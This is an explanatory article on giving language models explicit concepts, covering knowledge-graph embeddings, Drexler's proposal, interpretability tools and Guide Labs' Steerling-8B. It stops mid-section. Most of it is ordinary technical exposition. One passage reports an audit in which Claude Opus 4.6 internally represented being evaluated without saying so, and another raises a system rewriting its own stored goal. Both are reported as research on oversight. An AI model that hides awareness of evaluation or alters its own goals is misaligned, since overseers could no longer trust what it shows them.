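# Teaching language models explicit concepts to make them smaller and easier to inspect

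## What it means to give a language model explicit concepts

A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. It stores its knowledge, from grammar to historical facts, in billions of learned numbers, called parameters, that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Some researchers want at least part of that knowledge in explicit form. In some of their designs, every prediction passes through a list of named ideas, while in others the model retrieves facts from a database as it writes. In this work, a concept is a unit of meaning that a person recognises, paired with the number or vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents it inside the model.

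Researchers hope that explicit concepts will make language models smaller and easier to inspect and correct. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory it needs. A network that did not have to memorise every date and telephone number might do the same job with fewer parameters. If people could also read the model's contents, they could see which concept or fact lay behind an answer and change it if it was wrong.

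Making a model smaller and making it easier to inspect are separate goals that require different evidence. A layer of labelled concepts can make a model easier to read, but it adds parameters, while ordinary compression shrinks a model and leaves it just as opaque. To show that explicit concepts save space, a builder has to compare the system with ordinary models trained on the same data. Before claiming that people can inspect it, the builder has to show that the labels are true and that an edit changes what it should.

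### How text becomes a prediction

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the two main parts of each layer in the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each position separately:

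$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}\,W_1)\,W_2$$

The vector $\tilde{h}$ comes out of the attention step, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are grids of parameters, and "act" is a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The vector is typically four times longer between the two grids. Each entry in this longer vector is a neuron, which fires when its value is positive. If the model's ordinary vectors have 4,096 entries, the two grids of a single layer hold about 134 million parameters.

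At each position in the text, the model computes a vector called the hidden state. To predict the next token, it multiplies the final hidden state entry by entry with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. Each sum is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total of the results. Suppose the text so far is "Napoleon was born in", and the only candidates are "Ajaccio" with a logit of 9, "Paris" with 6 and "the" with 5. "Ajaccio" then gets a probability of about 94 per cent, and "Paris" less than 5 per cent.

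During training, the model processes real text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. This procedure doesn't reserve a place for each fact. A sentence about Ajaccio changes parameters that also help with tax law and French spelling, and the fact is stored as the combined effect of many small changes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents a vast number of concepts by encoding each one as a combination of many neurons' activity. A single neuron therefore fires on seemingly unrelated inputs. Feldhus and Kopf call superposition an efficient use of limited parameters. If so, giving each concept its own labelled slot may well take more room, which would make it harder to build a smaller system.

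### Facts as vectors

Databases of explicit facts are much older than large language models. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio). People can read and edit these triples, but a neural network needs numbers to compute with. "Knowledge embedding", in its older technical sense, means translating the graph into vectors. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) defines it as a mapping into a continuous, low-dimensional space that preserves the graph's structure. The term is now also used loosely for any method that gives a model explicit concepts or facts.

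TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, is the simplest well-known method. It gives every entity and every relation a vector and asks that, for each true triple,

$$\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{t}$$

where **h** stands for the entity, **r** for the relation and **t** for the value. With vectors of only two numbers, let Napoleon be (0.6, 0.8) and birthplace (0.4, −0.8). Their sum is (1, 0). If Ajaccio lies at (0.98, 0.20), the sum misses it by about 0.2. If Paris lies at (0, 1), the sum misses it by about 1.4, so the method ranks Ajaccio as the better answer.

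The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. *Leveraging Lexical Resources for Learning Entity Embeddings in Multi-Relational Data* (2016) describes the procedure. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing the entity or the value with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors until the false triple's error exceeds the true triple's by more than a fixed margin. Entity vectors must keep a length of 1, because otherwise the program could satisfy the margin just by making them all longer.

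This simplicity causes problems when several entities share a value. Napoleon's brother Lucien was also born in Ajaccio, and if adding the "birthplace" vector to either brother's vector must give the same point, the two brothers must have nearly the same vector. *Composing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that TransE suits relations that pair one entity with one value and handles other relations badly. A successor, TransH, first projects the entities onto a plane specific to the relation, so the brothers can share a point on that plane even if their original vectors differ.

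Around 2019 several groups combined such vectors with language models. *KEPLER* (2019) trained one network both to fill in words missing from a text and to turn written descriptions of entities into vectors that fit known triples, as in TransE. It aimed to represent language and facts in a single space, and the combined training helped on both language and knowledge-graph tasks. ERNIE and KnowBERT, also from 2019, mixed precomputed entity vectors into the hidden states wherever a text mentioned the entity.

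KEPLER, though, uses the knowledge graph only for training. Afterwards, the graph's facts are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate entry to edit if someone wants to correct Napoleon's birthplace. Better use of facts is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model smaller or easier to inspect.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the explicit structure to survive training. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued that machines should be able to write things worth keeping in a medium that suits them better than English. His full report, *QNRs*, calls this medium quasilinguistic neural representations. These are graphs whose nodes carry vectors. Each vector replaces a word but can express far more, and the graph replaces a sentence's grammar with links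 that can form any pattern. For example, "The old bridge is unsafe" might become two linked nodes, one with a vector for this bridge's age, material and condition, and the other with a vector for the kind and degree of danger. Machine learning would shape these representations, so people would not design them by hand.

Drexler's argument concerns both the size of models and how easy they are to inspect. On size, he pointed out that large language models had memorised telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi, and he found it implausible that training a trillion-parameter network is the best way to store the 824th digit. Detailed knowledge could go into an external store that the model searches by similarity between vectors, while the network kept common sense and the skills it uses constantly.

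The forum post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* applies the idea to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It argues that the graph structure should push a system towards units with distinct meanings, so that people could translate some of the contents into ordinary language, with some loss of meaning. Even in the worst plausible case, a reader could tell that an entry concerned stars and not molecules, without understanding its actual content. Separate entries would also make correction practical, somewhat like editing a list of statements, and many systems could draw on one shared store that people revise independently of any system's own experience. The store could also absorb history, law, fiction and moral argument, so a system could consult a rich model of what people care about when it weighs an action.

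The sharpest objection in the discussion under the post was called "conservation of computation". Suppose an unconstrained network does impressive things with representations that people cannot follow. If a designer forces it to use simple graphs of understandable pieces and it still does all those things, the hard-to-follow part has most likely moved into whatever the designer left unconstrained. On this view, the designer is working against the training process, which gets harder as training becomes more powerful. The commenter still thought the graphs were useful as a rough picture of what a system knows. Drexler replied that the way a system distributes computation, learning and storage does affect where its knowledge ends up. He expected many specialised services, each with about the resources its task requires, and thought it was wrong to picture one agent with one search process. He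 granted that the skills would stay in opaque networks, which the store would complement.

The reply is reasonable, but it still leaves part of the system unreadable, and experiments would have to show how large that part is. Drexler made his argument without a trained system that could settle the question. The same concern applies to concept-based models, where it can be measured as leakage, the information that a concept's activation carries but its label does not describe.

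Other readers had narrower complaints. One could not see how a syntax over vectors would generalise formal logic and natural language, and asked for a short mathematical definition. Another pointed out that the proposal did not deal with the way meanings drift in both languages and neural representations. A sympathetic reviewer expected the approach to speed up AI capabilities modestly and help alignment somewhat more, but wondered what would happen once a system could rewrite the stored description of its own goal.

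### Reading a finished model

Most work on understanding language models does not change how they are built. In after-the-fact interpretation, researchers take a finished model that was not trained to be explainable and try to work out what its hidden states mean.

The oldest common tool is the probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects hidden states from texts with and without some property, such as legal language, and trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the hidden states carry information about the property, but the model may not use that information. A probe also detects only the properties the researcher thought to test for.

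Sparse autoencoders don't need a fixed list of concepts. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to break a hidden state into parts and rebuild it from them. A sparse autoencoder has far more internal units, called features, than the hidden state has entries, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. The main difference from a model with built-in concepts is that the labels are written after the features have been learned.

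Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated uncertainty, and requiring it to beat explicit alternatives.

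In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) cites experiments in which autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on several standard tests, and he notes that two training runs from different random starting points yield different features. He draws the more radical conclusion that better tools will not fix this, because ordinary training lets a model represent the same concept in several ways and the tool cannot identify which one matters. He compares the practice to reading tea leaves. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which builds models with concepts inside them, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the comparison with random components is a fair test and defenders of the method need to answer it.

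Autoencoders also lose some of the information in a model's hidden states. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the hidden states at a single layer with the rebuilt versions would usually reduce the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This estimate relies on extrapolation and applies to the autoencoders of 2024. By 2026, people who used the method daily had more practical complaints. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features concern syntax or other matters irrelevant to an auditor.

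More recently, researchers have disputed whether the network needs untangling at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He suggests that neurons that seem to detect a jumble of unrelated things have often expanded from a single original job. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable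 and can be described concisely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but regretted that outsiders cannot check it on the leading laboratories' unpublished architectures.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". If the hypothesis holds up, there is less reason to build in explicit concepts to make a model easier to read. They might still make it easier to correct, since someone can know what a neuron does without being able to change one fact safely.

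The large laboratories have meanwhile scaled back their ambition to explain models completely. The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translation tools, though the team does not yet trust them as a primary line of defence.

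*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Training starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to rebuild the hidden state from those words alone. The pair is rewarded when the rebuilt version is close to the original. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked these findings by other means.

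This is a strong alternative to explicit concepts for anyone who mainly wants to inspect a model, because it works on existing models. But it doesn't make them smaller, and a description of a hidden state is not an entry that someone can correct.

### Inside the computation or outside it

One place to put explicit knowledge is inside the model's computation. A concept layer rewrites the hidden state as a sum of concepts just before the model computes its logits. Each logit is a sum of products, so we can calculate how much each concept added to a word's score. Guide Labs built the eight-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B this way. A residual holds whatever the concepts don't capture and also feeds into the prediction, so the model is readable only to the extent that the residual is small and the concepts' labels are accurate.

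The other place to put explicit concepts is a fact store, a database of triples or similar entries that the model queries while it writes. Someone who finds a wrong birthplace in the store can correct it without retraining the model. The network also no longer has to memorise these facts, which is a more direct reason to expect a smaller system. But only the facts become readable, because the network's parameters still determine what it looks up and how it uses the answer.

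A concept layer affects more of the model's behaviour than a fact store does, covering tone, topic and style as well as facts, but it takes more preparation. A fact store can start from an existing knowledge graph, while a concept layer with labels needs someone to choose the concepts and then find them in the training text.

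## Making the list of concepts and labelling the training text

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 works on concept layers and found that some researchers name the concepts first and train a network to detect them, while others look for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. The earliest work used datasets in which experts had already marked every concept, but such datasets are rare. More than 80 per cent of the works in the review deal only with images, where many concepts are visible things such as a bed or a lamp. It is less obvious which concepts to list for text. Knab and colleagues say the list has to be long enough for the task but short enough for people to inspect.

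### Where a list can come from

The simplest list is a dictionary. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English from 1961, and had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. They ran the scenarios through a language model and derived a vector for each word from its hidden states. A list like this is easy to make, covers ordinary vocabulary, and has an obvious label for every entry. But many ideas have no word of their own. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the main paper on Steerling-8B, object that single words cannot capture specialist ideas or topics that run over several sentences. They want a list that includes concepts like "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". Luo and colleagues allow for gaps in their dictionary by keeping the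 part of the hidden state that their 40,000 vectors leave unexplained, because it may contain useful information such as grammar.

A language model can also write the list of concepts. A researcher building a system to sort news stories, for example, can ask ChatGPT which concepts would help to tell business from sport. CB-LLM's builders used this method. Madsen and colleagues grant that such lists have good labels, but find them far too narrow for a model that must handle code and mathematics as well as prose. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* that the list depends on what the language model already knows and not on the texts at hand.

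CT-CBM builds its list of concepts from the texts and stops adding to it when it seems long enough. The method adds a concept layer to an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories. In the published version, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a small language model first lists topics for each text. A clustering program then groups topics with similar meanings, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". Each candidate concept's score is its importance to the classifier's decisions multiplied by the accuracy with which a simple test can detect it in the hidden state.

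The program starts with enough high-scoring concepts to cover at least 99 per cent of the training texts, then adds more in rounds. In each round, it trains one version of the model that uses only the concepts and another that also has a residual. When the concepts-only version comes within 5 per cent of the other's performance, the program stops and discards the residual.

On five datasets, CT-CBM used 12 to 19 concepts, compared with 41 to 78 for two rival methods. When it sorted news stories with a classifier called BERT, it got 90.6 per cent right, compared with 91.0 per cent for the original classifier. It also detected its concepts more reliably than the rivals did, scoring 74.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, against 68.8 and 56.0. But these detection scores depend on concept labels from a rival's procedure, which takes more computation because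 it checks every concept against every text. With CT-CBM's own labels, the score on news stories fell to 52.1, slightly below the rival's 54.8.

A "complete" list can still lose information. The finished model classified 56.7 per cent of medical abstracts correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent for the original classifier. This can happen because the stopping rule compares the two new versions with each other, not with the original. Some of the automatically generated concept names are also poor. When the researchers changed "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a business story, the model reclassified it as technology through a concept called "Security and identification methods". Bhan and colleagues tested only classification. A dozen concepts may be enough to sort news into a few categories, but a model that writes about anything needs many more.

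The remaining option is to take the list from a model that is already trained, for example from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This can find concepts that no one would have thought to list, but they have to be named afterwards, and the names may be wrong. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) treats the names as hypotheses and doesn't use them to find the concepts.

Sparse autoencoders may also find the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real models, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones. Madsen and colleagues also point out that features found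 in an old model may not correspond to topics in a new model's training text.

### From documents to tags

Guide Labs found no existing list that was both readable and broad enough to train a general language model, so it built one. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) introduced the system, and Madsen and colleagues describe it in more detail. Like CT-CBM, Atlas tags texts, clusters the tags and names the clusters, but on a far larger scale.

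Guide Labs began with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program divided them into 44 million chunks, adding sentences to each chunk until it reached 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code, where a single idea often takes more space. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, then tagged each chunk by filling in a form of roughly four to six fields. The form for mathematics has fields for the proof technique and the difficulty, and the one for code has a field for the programming language. Guide Labs chose Mistral because it was the smallest model that reliably followed the form, which mattered because an error rate of 1 per cent would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks.

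A web page about Pokémon, the video-game and television franchise, illustrates the tagging. The first chunk explains how a game raises the odds of meeting a rare "Shiny" creature. Each creature added to a streak gives the game two more attempts to produce one, up to a maximum of 41. The second chunk retells a fishing scene from the television series, in which a girl hooks a creature and her own Pokémon hides behind her instead of fighting. Mistral gave the two chunks these tags:

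| Field | Game chunk | Television chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | gaming, mechanics, video-games, Pokemon, shiny-mechanics | fiction, media-franchise, anime, pokemon, adventure |
| Purpose | informational-guide, explanatory, how-to | narrative, storytelling, character-development |
| Tone | neutral, informative, technical | casual, descriptive, lighthearted |
| Minor topics | gaming-progress, streaks, gaming-algorithms, random-generation | fishing-techniques, lure-use, pokemon-battles, strategy-mistakes |

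A single set of tags for the whole page might have included little more than "Pokémon". The tagging is loose, and the game chunk is tagged "how-to" even though it gives no instructions. Guide Labs accepted extra tags at this stage because later steps can merge or remove them but cannot recover a concept that the tagging missed.

### From tags to concepts

Mistral produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Only about 1 million of these appeared more than 15 times. To group tags with the same meaning, Guide Labs used a small network to turn each tag into a vector of 768 numbers, so that "missing dog" lies close to "missing pet incident". It then ran k-means on the vectors. This algorithm divides points into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

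Guide Labs tried numbers of clusters from 100 to 100,000. Too few clusters grouped unrelated ideas together, and too many split one idea among several clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the ratings levelled off by about 80,000 clusters, so the company used that number. It kept a cluster only if the central tags scored at least 9 out of 10, the outermost tags at least 7 and a random selection at least 8. This removed 17,443 clusters and left 62,557.

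For each survivor, Mistral read 50 to 100 tags and wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Many labels were near-duplicates, so a program linked those with similar meanings and a language model wrote a joint label for each group. The first round of merging left about 39,000 concepts, and further rounds reduced that to roughly 33,600. Guide Labs then added about 80 labels of its own for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732.

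Converting tags into broader concepts loses some detail. Monson and colleagues show a passage about a Mesopotamian myth in which a farmer and the god Dumuzi compete to marry the goddess Inanna. The tag "goddess-suitors" became the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", and "character-conflicts" became "Interpersonal disputes". Both concepts are defensible as broad headings, but neither indicates that the story is about rival suitors.

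### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Guide Labs wanted to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text, divided into 11 billion chunks. To do this, the company trained a much smaller model, the annotator, built on a network with 0.6 billion parameters. The annotator turns each chunk into a vector and compares it with a learned vector for each topic concept. If the match is close enough, it labels the chunk with that concept.

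The annotator learned from about 2.3 million of the chunks Mistral had tagged, which Guide Labs selected so that rare concepts would have enough examples. A concept counted as present in a chunk if the chunk had a tag from that concept's cluster, but nothing in the data marked a concept as absent. When the television chunk has no label for marine animals, for example, the concept may be missing from the text, or Mistral may not have tagged it.

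Treating every missing label as a "no" would teach the annotator to repeat Mistral's omissions, so Guide Labs used a training objective designed for data with only positive labels. The standard form of such an objective first penalises the model as if every unlabelled concept were absent. It then subtracts the part of the penalty that probably falls on concepts that are present, without letting the result go below zero.

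The same gap makes it hard to measure the annotator's precision, the share of its predictions that are correct. Suppose it proposes ten concepts for the television chunk. Six match the labels derived from Mistral's tags, and three of the other four are also present in the text. The true precision is 90 per cent, but the precision calculated from the labels is 60 per cent, because all four unlabelled concepts count as mistakes. Guide Labs used such figures to compare training runs, but did not trust them as absolute measures of quality.

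Guide Labs had Mistral rate the annotator's labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). On about 597,000 chunks that the annotator had not trained on, its 4.93 million predicted labels averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". Mistral's original tags had averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50, so the annotator's labels, which are used to train the language model, scored lowest of the three sets. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3, but on chunks that the annotator had trained on. Guide Labs counts any score of 2 or more as a success, although it told Mistral that a 2 means weakly present or tangentially related.

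Mistral had also written the tags and named the clusters, so it was judging its own work. People who rated matched samples of only 50 chunks each gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is some evidence that it was not too lenient. A more serious problem is that the judge sees only the labels that the annotator proposes, so these scores will not reveal a concept that the annotator regularly overlooks.

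### Would people recognise the concepts?

Labels that mean nothing to people are of little use, even if the annotator applies them perfectly. A language model can write a convincing name for a cluster whose tags share only a word, and another language model may well approve that name. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study with human raters.

They represented each concept by a list of words that are unusually common in the chunks with that label. They ranked the words by lift, the frequency of a word *w* in chunks with concept *c* divided by its frequency in all chunks:

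$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "lure" made up one in 500 words in chunks about fishing and one in 100,000 words overall, its lift would be 200. A minimum-frequency rule removed words too rare for the ratio to be reliable.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without Atlas's labels or the original texts. They named each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 303 responses, typically three per concept, with an average rating of 3.52. In 55 per cent of responses, the rater found a recognisable concept (a score of 4 or 5). Another 27 per cent were borderline, and 17 per cent judged the words incoherent or noisy. Raters agreed moderately with one another. About 43 per cent of the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts, and the rest came from disagreement about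 the same concept.

The second phase covered 34 of the concepts. Eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The names were Atlas's label, two human names from the first phase, and two decoys. One decoy came from a nearby place in a subject classification, and the other was a concept whose label had a similar vector. In a few cases there was no second human name, so the researchers used a deliberately vague filler.

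| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas (machine) | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human | 3.50 | 402 |
| Decoy with a similar vector | 2.72 | 205 |
| Decoy from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
| Filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The low scores for the decoys show that the raters did not approve every plausible phrase. They gave a 4 or 5 to Atlas's labels in 79 per cent of ratings and to human names in 63 per cent. After allowing for differences between raters and between concepts, Madsen and colleagues estimate that Atlas's labels scored 0.47 points higher than human names, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.28 to 0.65. The lead was 0.22 points on word lists that people had found incoherent and above 0.5 on the others. A model that was merely good at inventing plausible names should have done about as well on the incoherent lists as on the others.

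We can therefore be fairly confident that, on average, Mistral names these concepts at least as well as people do under the same test. Each side had an advantage in the comparison. Mistral worked from tags that often made the topic explicit, while people had only the word lists. But the raters judged every name against those word lists, which Mistral had not seen.

The study is much weaker evidence about the whole library. Thirty-four concepts are only about one in a thousand of those in the library. The first phase also sampled evenly across subjects, so science supplied only ten of the 100 concepts, although it makes up 38 per cent of the library. If word lists from physics and mathematics are harder for non-specialists to recognise, the share of noise in the full library could be well above 17 per cent. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated how Atlas makes labels,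 not each concept, and that some uses will need further checks. The raters also saw none of the original texts, so their scores cannot show whether the annotator labels the chunks correctly.

### What is on the list, and who decides

Guide Labs sorted its concepts by the Library of Congress classification, which many American libraries use to shelve books. Science is the largest group, followed by technology and social sciences, with 15 per cent each, and medicine, with 8 per cent. Analysis, geometry and algebra account for more than 3,700 concepts. Madsen and colleagues are only partly right that the distribution mirrors the training text and not anyone's view of which subjects matter, because Guide Labs chose the documents from which Atlas drew its concepts. It used roughly a million documents from each category, which gave mathematics and academic writing a large share. Someone who wants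 to know whether a model is being manipulative might prefer finer distinctions among kinds of manipulation to more concepts in algebra.

Another problem is that some labels are so common that a reader learns almost nothing about a particular passage from them. In March 2026 Guide Labs released a second set of labels for about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, made with an improved version of Atlas. Monson (2026), in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, reports that the label "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58 per cent of the chunks of text and "Informational" to 79.82 per cent. The new library has 16,790 concepts, about half as many as the first, so neither number should be taken as a count of the ideas in text.

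The list also omits patterns that help a model predict words but that a topic tagger is unlikely to label. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts that the trained model formed without labels, including British spelling, typing errors, broken character codes and the word for "you" in six languages. The list leaves out individual facts as well. A concept such as "Ancient Mesopotamian studies" can show that a passage is about Mesopotamia, but the list has no entry that someone could edit to correct which suitor Inanna married.

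Guide Labs made most of the decisions behind the list. It picked the documents, designed the forms, set the thresholds and wrote the short lists for tone, demographic groups and alignment. It had Mistral name most of the concepts, so Mistral's tendencies affect which distinctions the list makes. Guide Labs fixes the labels before training, so these choices determine which known concepts the model can learn.

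## Training a model from scratch so that its predictions pass through concepts

A builder can make a model use concepts by placing a concept layer on the path to its prediction. Labelling concepts in the training text doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to image classifiers. One part of the network scores each concept in an image, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone. The paper's bird-identification model used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second model graded arthritis in knee X-rays. Both were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and people could correct their concept scores. If someone corrects the score for a bird's wing colour, for example, the model predicts the species again using the new score.

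A fixed list of concepts works for naming birds, but a model that generates pictures or text needs more information than any list contains. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a second channel for whatever the labelled concepts leave out. A training penalty, the orthogonality loss, pushes the vectors in the two channels towards right angles so that they carry different information. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the same idea to models that fill gaps in protein sequences. Ismail and Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, whose Steerling-8B extends the design to general text and tens of thousands of known concepts.

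### A model that fills in blanks

Steerling is a text-diffusion model, which trains on text with some tokens replaced by a special mask token and learns to predict the originals. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks. It predicts all of them at once, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is full. Then it starts the next block.

When filling a gap, the model can use words on both sides within the same block, as well as any earlier blocks. Because it never uses later blocks, it can store its computations for finished blocks and reuse them, as ordinary language models do. An earlier method, block diffusion, follows the same pattern but needs a clean copy of the text alongside the masked one during training. Madsen and colleagues left out the clean copy, which roughly halved the computation needed for training.

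Guide Labs chose diffusion for two main reasons. First, concepts usually extend over a phrase, and a diffusion model predicts several tokens together. Second, the mask gives the model a learned way to represent missing information, so we can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by replacing it with a mask and comparing the outputs. An ordinary language model wasn't trained on masked words, so its output might change only because the input is unfamiliar. The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, and Guide Labs also built it into models that predict the next token.

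### Splitting the hidden state and the logit

Before the concept layer, Steerling is a fairly standard Transformer. It has 32 layers and produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers at each position. The concept layer then rewrites this as a sum:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known concepts supply $\hat{k}$, the discovered concepts supply $\hat{u}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. To compute $\hat{k}$, a small network called the known head reads *h* and gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector as long as the hidden state. The layer multiplies each concept's vector by its activation and adds up the results:

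$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

where $k_i$ is the activation of concept *i* and $K_i$ is its vector. Another head does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting both sums from *h*.

Full vectors for all the discovered concepts would take about 414 million parameters. Guide Labs instead gave each concept 256 numbers and used one shared matrix to expand them to 4,096, which takes about 27 million parameters. In tests on small models, this barely affected the quality of the predictions. But it made the models somewhat harder to inspect, because the share of the prediction that came from concepts fell from about 0.90 to 0.80 as the residual compensated for the less flexible vectors.

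A token's logit is still the sum of the products of the hidden state and the token's stored vector, or output row, $W_y$. Because the hidden state is now a sum of parts, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

In a toy model whose vectors have two entries, the two known concepts are sport, with the vector (2, 0), and law, with the vector (0, 1). The text is about a football game, and we want the logit for "match", whose output row is (1, 0.5).

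| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, activation 0.9 | (1.8, 0) | 1.80 |
| Law, activation 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| Discovered concepts | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.35 |
| Residual | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.05 |
| Whole hidden state | (2.1, 0.3) | 2.25 |

Sport supplies 80 per cent of the logit. If we set its activation to zero and leave everything else unchanged, the logit drops to 0.45. We have to keep the residual at its old value, because recalculating it would put back exactly what we removed.

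The parts add up exactly to the hidden state whatever concept vectors we choose, because the residual is defined as the remainder. Even random vectors with random labels would give an exact split, so we learn little about the concepts from exactness alone. A concept can also make a large contribution to a word's logit without affecting the prediction. If sport added 1.8 to every candidate's logit, removing it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

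Madsen and colleagues similarly distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes a concept's activation. It is semantically faithful if the label also describes what the activation encodes and the concepts account for enough of the prediction. The concept layer's arithmetic helps with causal faithfulness, but semantic faithfulness depends on training. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. In the toy case, splitting up the prediction shows how much sport contributed to "match", but not how the 32 layers below produced an activation of 0.9.

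To explain a longer passage, Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens. It also built an index for finding the training passages most similar to an output, though similarity doesn't establish that those passages influenced the output. The index takes up about 808 gigabytes, roughly 50 times as much as the model's parameters at two bytes each, but users can run the model without it.

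### What the training rewards

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Steerling's main training objective is the sum of four equally weighted losses.

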